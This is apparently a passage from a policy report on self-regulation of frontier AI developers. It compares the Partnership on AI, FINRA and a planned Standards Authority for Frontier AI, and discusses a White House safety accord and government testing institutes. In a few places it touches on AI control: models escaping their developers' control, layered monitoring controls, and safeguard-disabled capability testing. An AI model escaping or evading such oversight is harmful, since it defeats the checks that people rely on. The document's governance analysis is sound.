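Powerful organizations can also keep others out. The National Coal Policy Project brought American industry and environmentalists together in the late 1970s to settle disputes about coal. Its convenors did not invite the United Mine Workers. Barbara Gray and T. M. Hay, whose 1986 study Hardy and Phillips cite, found that the convenors wanted to "limit the diversity of viewpoints". The convenors had thought carefully about whom to include, and the candidates' power often influenced their choices.

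Their reasoning had some merit, since industry and environmentalists were old opponents and each further party would have made agreement harder. The project produced a long list of joint recommendations in 1978, but few became law. The union's absence may have contributed, although the project had no power to make anyone adopt its proposals.

Excluding people makes agreement easier partly because members can accept measures that harm those left out. Mine owners and environmentalists, for instance, could have agreed on a measure that eliminated miners' jobs. Similarly, three rich AI developers might agree on a testing standard that only a company with hundreds of safety staff could meet. Even if they sincerely believed in the standard, it would burden their smaller competitors. Agreement among the members of a narrow body is therefore weak evidence that its rules are fair or that anyone else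 will follow them.

### The Partnership on AI

AI companies have already tried a body with broad membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to develop good practices, improve public understanding and provide a place for discussion. Apple joined a few months later. The board had equal numbers of corporate and outside directors, and membership grew to around a hundred organizations, including universities, news organizations and human rights groups.

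The Partnership produced useful work. In 2019 it published a critical report on the software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It launched a public database of AI incidents in 2020, and in 2023 it issued guidance on synthetic media and on the safe release of large AI models. This work gave it no control over what its members released. In Trist's terms, it did a fair amount of appreciation (spotting and discussing problems) but almost no regulation.

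Two departures show the strain. Baidu, which became the first Chinese member in 2018, did not renew for 2020. The stated reason was cost, though US-China relations were also getting worse. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, having seen no sign that the Partnership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Like the British Refugee Council, Access Now faced a dilemma, because staying gives a critic some influence but also makes the powerful members look more open than they are.

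Wide membership can't be blamed for all of this, since a small body with no power over its members might have changed just as little. But wide membership does make it harder for members to trust one another with secrets. Three companies form 3 pairs that must trust each other, nine form 36, and a hundred organizations form 4,950. A wide body can publish guidance, but it is a poor place to discuss an unpatched weakness in a member's model.

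Google helped found the Partnership, and ten years later it was working on a much narrower body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the plan to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind.

### Who a body of three developers would leave out

The three kinds of power roughly show who has a stake in frontier AI and what each party could bring to a common body. The entries are based on judgement.

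| Group | Formal authority | Critical resources | Discursive legitimacy | Place in a body of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US developers | Over their own models | Very strong: models, researchers, knowledge of failures | Disputed | Full members |
| Chinese developers | Over their own models, under Chinese law | Strong: capable models, many free to download | Weak in Washington, stronger at home | None |
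| Open-weight developers | Little after a model's release | Models that users can change and run themselves | Moderate: they speak for users who want independence | Mostly none |
| Chip and cloud firms | Over their own sales and contracts | Very strong: computing power | Weak, because their commercial interest is obvious | Google's own chip and cloud businesses only |
| Employees | Almost none | Strong if they act together: skills and inside knowledge | Strong when they speak against their own interest | Through their managers |
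| Evaluators | None unless a law or contract grants it | Expertise, but they need access to models | Strong while they remain independent | None |
| Governments | Strong within their borders | Money, intelligence and buying power | Varies with how well they represent the public | None |
| Affected public | Indirect, through elections | Weak unless organized | Strong, but many groups claim to speak for it | None |

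The three companies have plenty of resources but no authority over anyone else, and others could challenge their legitimacy. A body limited to them would also leave out the developers that most need a common standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the US, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe, none of which would belong. A three-member body would be a reasonable first step towards covering the industry, but if it never expanded, it would spend its effort on companies that already do more on safety than most.

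Excluded companies might also dispute the standard. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's complaint that the index penalized open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral's models have open weights, meaning customers can download the numbers that determine how a model behaves and then add the safety controls they need. Mistral also saw a risk in a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Mistral has an obvious interest in saying so, and its answer does not address customers who remove safety controls, but its objection to closed doors would apply strongly to a three-company body.

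Employees are easy to overlook because their employers will already be represented. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged over the following days, then grew further when AI chief executives called for a slowdown. Coxon had no authority and was giving up his access to inside information, so his influence came almost entirely from legitimacy. Employees have also made a collective statement, Pacing the Frontier. If the body hears from employees only after they resign, it will learn of some problems late.

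### Whether Chinese developers should join

American firms increasingly rely on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and gave low cost, good performance and easy customization as reasons. A developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Safety rules that covered only American developers would therefore miss some of the AI that American companies use.

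Chinese developers have also made safety commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of domestic commitments through an industry alliance. In February 2025, several Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An American or international body would therefore have Chinese organizations to talk to.

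Signing takes little effort, and DeepSeek received a failing grade a year and a half after it signed. But the index doesn't support a rule based on nationality. Only three of the nine companies it covered failed, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists their scores as 0.65 for xAI, 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for Mistral. A body open to any American developer but closed to Chinese ones would admit xAI and exclude Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both scored higher.

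The strongest argument against joint membership is distrust over copying. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In talks with the US, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters, November 2026).

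American developers will be reluctant to share detailed test results with companies they suspect of copying their work, because those results can reveal what a model can do and how its makers trained it. Each government might also press its own companies to pass on what they learn from the other side. The committee chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, so a body that admitted the makers of those models could lose political support in Washington. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests from its title alone that the wider diplomacy was not helping.

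Full joint membership for American and Chinese developers would probably fail at present, and trying for it could delay everything else. But complete separation is unnecessary. A body based in the US and a Chinese counterpart could agree on what counts as a serious incident, keep an emergency contact open, and warn each other when a model escapes its developer's control. These steps would reveal few commercial secrets and address the risk that developers in the two countries most clearly share. They would not let either side check that the other was following its rules. The founders could still base membership on a developer's abilities and conduct instead of its nationality, so that Chinese companies could join later without a change in the rules.

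### Who may speak for safety

Even among Americans who worry about AI, nobody has an undisputed right to represent safety. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, opponents of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, specifically objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

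Accounts of the Center's role differ. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says it "joined" a coalition. Six days later, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026), by Hiscott and the Center's executive director, Hendrycks, said the Center had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. An advocacy group may properly organize a petition, but a convenor's role should be clear from the start, especially if the group may later seek a seat on a common body.

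In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson gave critics a general answer, saying the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could also succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. This explains why a company that fears AI might build it anyway, but it does not address the complaint about the pause commitments.

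Evidence on Anthropic's record is mixed. It received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, but that grade was only a C+, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against the company. These judgements are compatible, since a developer can be safer than its rivals and still not be safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly judges the company's safety culture to be relatively strong but inadequate. He also gives the lobbying charge some support. A leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing.

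The signatories were using contention, in Hardy and Phillips's sense. They could not give Anthropic orders or cut off its money, so they attacked its right to speak for safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler also has a stake in who speaks for safety, because he co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

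The coalition's signatories agree that Anthropic should not represent safety, but they would surely disagree about who should. The signatories include leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

Some critics also reject the usual definition of the problem. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, says that Anthropic has concentrated too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Definitions matter in other domains too. *Managing Multiple Identities* (Phillips and Hardy, 1997) examined how organizations in the British refugee system shaped the idea of a refugee. If a new body defines safety only as the prevention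 of catastrophe, its agenda will exclude Khlaaf's concerns even if she is a member.

Representing the public raises similar difficulties. Trade unions have entered the AI debate partly through *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organizations, makes a broader claim with its slogan, "Humanity has a Coalition". Its members may represent many people well, but the public did not choose them.

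A single seat for "safety" or "the public" would therefore cause a dispute over who should fill it, and it would let the developers pick the most agreeable candidate. Several seats would work better, with evaluators, unions, employees and groups concerned with current harms each choosing their own representatives. These members would need funding that the developers could not withdraw, and the right to publish their disagreements. They would not need to see every secret, because a small technical group could handle dangerous details while the wider membership decided what counts as a problem and how much risk is acceptable. This will be slower for developers than meeting by themselves, but it would give the people who bear most of the risk some power over the rules.

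## Setting up a self-regulatory body and giving it authority

A self-regulatory organization is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Having a say over those rules is of little use if developers can ignore them, so the organization needs some way to penalize violations.

A self-regulatory body can't enforce a penalty larger than what a member would lose by leaving. In the earlier example of five AI developers, a company gained 6 units by skipping a safety test. If inspectors catch 30 percent of violations, only a fine above 20 units will deter it, because 30 percent of 20 is 6. But a company that values its membership at 10 units will quit rather than pay 20, so setting the fine that high won't deter it.

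### Four sources of authority

A contract is the quickest way to give the body authority. Members promise to follow the rules and accept stated penalties, and a court can hold them to it. Visa and Mastercard use contracts to spread the card industry's data security standard. A shop that wants to take cards has to accept the standard from its bank, and this works because shops badly need card payments. AI developers could sign a contract within weeks, but it would bind only those who signed, and they could leave with little consequence beyond embarrassment unless the body also gave them something valuable.

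Customers and insurers can make membership valuable. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894, because they were paying for the fires that bad wiring caused. Banks and hospitals could refuse to buy AI models that had not passed a common test. Insurers will press developers only if they expect to pay claims, and the law on whether they would have to is unsettled. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus.

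A government can also lend its authority to a private body. By 1965, doctors' and hospitals' associations had set up an organization, now called the Joint Commission, that accredited hospitals. That year Congress accepted its accreditation as evidence that a hospital met most of the conditions for Medicare payments. A hospital could still choose a government inspection instead, so the organization had influence but not a monopoly.

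Finally, a statute can require compliance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid, began in 1968, and its standards were voluntary at first. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and official investigators found that companies had violated the voluntary standards. Two years later, Congress made grid reliability standards enforceable.

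The 2026 AI proposals mostly copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA relies on a statute and a government supervisor.

### How brokers got their own regulator

In the early New Deal, American investment bankers wrote a code of fair competition that had the force of law. The Supreme Court struck down the system of industry codes in 1935. Many of the bankers wanted to keep theirs, but a voluntary association could do little about firms that stayed outside it. The Maloney Act of 1938 partly solved this problem by letting brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges form associations that could write rules and discipline members, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the act the following year.

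Membership was still legally voluntary, but the Act let the NASD forbid its members to give nonmembers the trade discounts they gave one another. A firm that stayed out had to buy from members at the public's price and could hardly compete in selling new issues, so most firms that needed the discounts joined. Congress did not require nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join until 1983.

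A commercial privilege can therefore achieve much of what a legal duty would. AI developers might try something similar by refusing to supply computing power or models to companies outside their body, but without a statute to protect them they would risk breaking antitrust law.

William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Maloney Act passed, described the government's role in self-regulation as keeping a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", though he hoped never to use it. The brokers had good reason to write decent rules because the SEC could otherwise write them itself.

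The NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA, which now oversees more than 3,000 firms. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

### From a rule to an expulsion

FINRA's staff draft a rule, usually consult members on it, and take it to the board. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing rules.

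Some routine rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC may take up to 240 days after publication to decide on a contested one. At the doubling rate METR measured, AI time horizons would grow four- to fivefold in that time. A supervised body for AI would need either a shorter deadline or the power to issue temporary rules.

How often examiners visit a firm depends on how risky it looks. Firms and their employees have to hand over documents and answer questions, and FINRA can suspend or bar those who refuse, without first having to prove fraud. Without this power, inspectors would have to rely on what firms chose to show them and would miss a good deal.

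When staff find a violation, the firm usually settles. Otherwise the case goes to a panel, typically made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Penalties range from a fine to expulsion. In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood, a trading app, $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million plus interest for failings that included outages and misleading information.

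FINRA relies on its power to exclude brokers from the business to enforce its fines. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled in *Fiero v. FINRA* that FINRA could not sue to collect a disciplinary fine. A broker can therefore avoid paying by leaving the business for good, but has to pay to stay in it, because the law offers almost no way to deal in securities with the public without belonging to FINRA.

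### When members steered the regulator

The NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, whose dealers were among its most powerful members. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers almost never quoted 70 of them at prices ending in an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been an eighth.

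In May 1994, newspapers reported the finding, which two outsiders had made using public data. Within days, dealers in several leading stocks began using odd eighths, which was more than their own regulator had achieved.

The SEC reported in August 1996 that the NASD had failed to properly investigate the pricing convention, had been lax about dealers who reported trades late or did not honour their quotes, and had let Nasdaq dealers gain too much influence over its disciplinary work. It also found that the NASD had treated some membership applicants unfairly, including firms whose quick trading annoyed the dealers. The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to spend another $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

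The SEC had overseen the NASD for more than half a century by then, so having a supervisor does not prevent capture. But the SEC could investigate and force changes once outsiders had exposed the problem, and nobody would have had that power over a wholly private body. Two layers of oversight help only if at least one of them acts on a warning. Supervision failed more completely in the case of Allen Stanford, whose firm sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, and the SEC's inspector general found that SEC staff had suspected a fraud since 1997.

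Some critics would abolish the arrangement. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an earlier article in the same outlet that called such bodies an opaque and unaccountable "administrative state inside the administrative state". The later article still argues that the model may suit AI, because AI changes much faster than federal agencies ordinarily make rules.

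### A constitutional limit

In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small Utah brokerage, in a case involving misuse of customers' money. Alpine appealed within FINRA. In 2023 FINRA accused it of continuing the violations and started a faster procedure, under which FINRA could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the case. Alpine went to court, arguing that the Constitution does not let a private body use government power without government control, a principle known as the private nondelegation doctrine.

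In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found that Alpine would probably win this argument about the faster procedure. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion would destroy the business before any public official had reviewed the case. The court did not stop the proceedings or rule that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

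Another appeals court had gone further in 2022 and struck down the law behind a national horse-racing regulator because the supervising agency could not modify the regulator's rules. Congress gave the agency that power within weeks. Thomas concludes that an AI body with legal force would need a supervisor to approve every rule, and that some courts may also require the supervisor to have the power to modify them.

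These rulings affect what a new AI body could do in an emergency. If it had statutory power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, a public official would probably have to be available to review the order very quickly. A voluntary body avoids the doctrine because it uses no government power, but lacking that power also makes it weaker.

Supervision by any federal agency would also expose the body to politics, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas would instead make the body's own board independent. Outsiders would hold a majority, governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. New governors would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones, which should exclude anyone either group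 sees as the other's agent.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed a FINRA-style body for AI. Independent technical experts would review models, with industry funding and federal oversight (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Altman and Musk, usually bitter rivals, both praised the idea, and Altman and Amodei published plans of their own. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role (Constantin, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). Bessent helped develop a version under the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it by late July, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026).

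The version with federal oversight then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. A longer account in Chinese, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further. According to reports described in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg had also advised Trump against the three companies' standards body.

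On 24 September the technology news site The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. People familiar with the matter told the site that the companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The body would reportedly support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would also spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. This would be useful because two companies can make the same promise and mean quite different things by it.

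The public record is uneven:

- **Confirmed.** OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times.
- **Reported from unnamed sources.** The name, launch date, functions and lack of federal oversight all come from The Information's sources. Stan notes that her own outlet had not verified them.
- **Undecided or unknown.** The working group had not settled the membership or whether the authority would run tests itself. Nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

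By early December, nothing public indicated that the body had opened, and the latest detailed reporting was from September. The working group was considering several possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, the founder and head of METR, was among the candidates for scientific adviser. According to 李, the group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list, so little can be inferred from the names beyond the sort of person the companies want.

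The authority would also write the tests that decide which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would reportedly fall outside the first round, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. It is awkward for the founders to hold this power, because a high threshold would exempt competitors, or perhaps a founder's own cheaper models, while a low one could burden small companies. Thomas warns that incumbents would set such a boundary to their own advantage and would have the government supervisor set it instead, but the planned authority has no such supervisor.

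Thomas's own starting point is a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. Outsiders can roughly check this figure, but he accepts that it measures the size of a training run rather than what the model can do. A company could build a dangerous model with less computing power and fall below the threshold, so he wants the supervisor to be able to designate companies individually and eventually to switch to a test of the model's abilities.

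### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report, Trump and six companies signed a separate voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. The White House's December list names Musk's company as SpaceX instead. Meta and Nvidia are notable because their chief executives had reportedly helped to stop the stronger plan.

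The companies agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from getting into other people's computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds.
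3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above.

Large banks use a similar layered arrangement. It can catch a careless manager or a control that exists only on paper, but it is less useful when the whole company, including its board, wants to take the risk.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised what the developers had already done to police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball quotes Zuckerberg telling reporters that "this is a start."

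For two months the commitments had no dates. The companies then met the administration's AI task force. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the FINRA model well. On 3 December the White House published the deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

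The accord's dates are an improvement, because reporters can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the deadlines measure activity more than safety. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the one for minimum standards, which each company sets for itself. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company met all its standards even if those standards were weak. The accord also sets no date by which auditors must finish, and it leaves their access and independence largely open.

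### How the three arrangements compare

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Three founders; wider membership undecided | Six companies that chose to sign |
| Rule approval | FINRA's board, then the SEC, which can also change rules | No government approval planned | Each company sets internal standards; signatories also meet to discuss common ones |
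| Inspection | FINRA examiners, who can demand documents and answers | Outside testers and certified auditors; its own testing role undecided | Internal team, auditor hired by the company, board committee |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with appeals to the SEC and courts | Not set out | None |
| Funding | Members' fees | Not announced; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money | No common fund announced |

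Like FINRA, the planned authority would have rules written by experts and probably industry funding. But it would lack the compulsory membership and public supervisor that make FINRA's penalties work. In this respect it looks more like the bankers' voluntary association of the mid-1930s than the NASD.

The authority and the accord could fill some of each other's gaps. If the authority wrote a common minimum standard and certified auditors, the accord's six signatories could use both, and all six auditors would then check roughly the same things. But Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would have to accept standards from a body founded by three of their competitors and customers, and they might well refuse unless they had a vote.

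Public promises have some legal effect even without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used this power against firms that broke their own privacy policies. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety controls also risks a lawsuit. But in both cases the company is liable for making a false statement, so a cautious company can protect itself by promising less.

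### Whether to start without the government

Bill Gates objected in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticized self-policing by AI labs at a conference in Amsterdam that month. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued, in comments that Duball quotes, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Critics can hold these views without doubting the companies' sincerity, because a developer can want a strict rule and still hesitate to enforce it against itself when a rival is about to release a model.

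Another objection is that the body might favour its founders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He sells competing models, so he would lose if strict standards favoured large companies. The NASD's history still gives his complaint some weight, because its dealers used its regulatory position to protect their profits for years before anyone stopped them. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry association, told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies mainly to respond to public concern.

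The best argument for starting anyway is that the alternative may be nothing. Trump opposes new AI legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. Even a willing Congress could take longer than the 18 months considered earlier to pass a law and set up an agency. The companies already employ many of the people who know how to test these models. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress normally allows civil servants to earn. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves important questions unanswered.

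A private start can also give lawmakers something to adopt. When Congress took up reliability standards for the power grid in 2005, it could draw on those engineers had been writing for decades. But it took 37 years and a huge blackout to make the standards binding. The investment bankers got their statute three years after they lost their code, and they had an SEC chairman ready to act if they did not. The difference suggests that a voluntary body gains legal authority faster when its members expect something worse from the government otherwise.

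That expectation is weak at present. Thomas thinks that without pressure, an industry body would serve its own interests best by writing one adequate set of rules and then stopping. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a specific subject by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's response was poor. Neither the accord nor the planned authority includes anything like this.

Even without a new statute, the government could put some pressure on developers to stay in the body. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust liability. The body could draft testing guidelines for approval by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that followed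 the guidelines. This would make leaving costly for any developer that wants government contracts. It would put less pressure on a developer that sells mainly to consumers, and a later president could end the arrangement.

The three companies can therefore reasonably begin without the government, provided that they don't treat the private body as a substitute for a law. Their charter could require them to publish the rules and any violations, commit them to support legislation, and give outsiders a majority on the board from the first day. To discourage members from quitting to avoid a fine, it could also require each company to deposit money with an independent trustee when it joins and leave it there for a year after it quits. In the example of the skipped test, a deposit of slightly more than 20 units would be enough.

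## What government AI institutes can do as coordinators

Several governments run AI safety institutes, under various names, that test advanced AI models and study their risks. These institutes have no models to sell, and developers let some of them test models before release. One of them might make a better referent organization than a body run by three of the companies, or might give the planned Standards Authority the independence it lacks. The British and American institutes are the obvious candidates, and they are in very different condition in late 2026.

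### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. At the same time, ministers narrowed its purpose to dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks or in making chemical or biological weapons, excluding bias and free speech. Critics like Khlaaf, who think the field worries too much about catastrophe, would see the narrower focus as a loss.

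The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute is not a regulator and works by agreement with developers, but it gets access that ordinary customers do not. In its latest hacking tests, it used OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled so it could measure what the models can do, not just what OpenAI lets the public do with them.

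The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the American institute's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year.

### The US centre

The American institute has had three names in three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it". By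 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact with the government on testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also has to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty is hard to reconcile with the others, because published test results showing a serious fault in an American model would give foreign regulators a reason to act.

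OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the centre in August 2024. The centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, though Meta was not among the five companies. Participation is voluntary, so the centre could do little except complain if a developer withheld a model or delivered it too late for thorough testing.

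Its budget is small for the job. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, it would pay for ten. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) then relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the White House's science adviser and its national cyber director.

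The centre also publishes less than it did. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an order to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, and in August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. But NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after news of the order. The centre is also seeking comments on NIST draft guidance about measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what its users can do. In October the data company Scale published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Outsiders can still learn how the centre thinks people should test models and what it found in a Chinese one, but they learn much less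 about American models.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names, although all three bodies still work on testing.

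The network's members compare methods, run some joint tests and publish what they learn, including a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation. The network has no legal authority over companies or its own members. It resembles Trist's class of domains with connections but no referent organization, since no member can act for the whole. China was not a founder, so the network could not represent the whole domain even if its members gave it more power.

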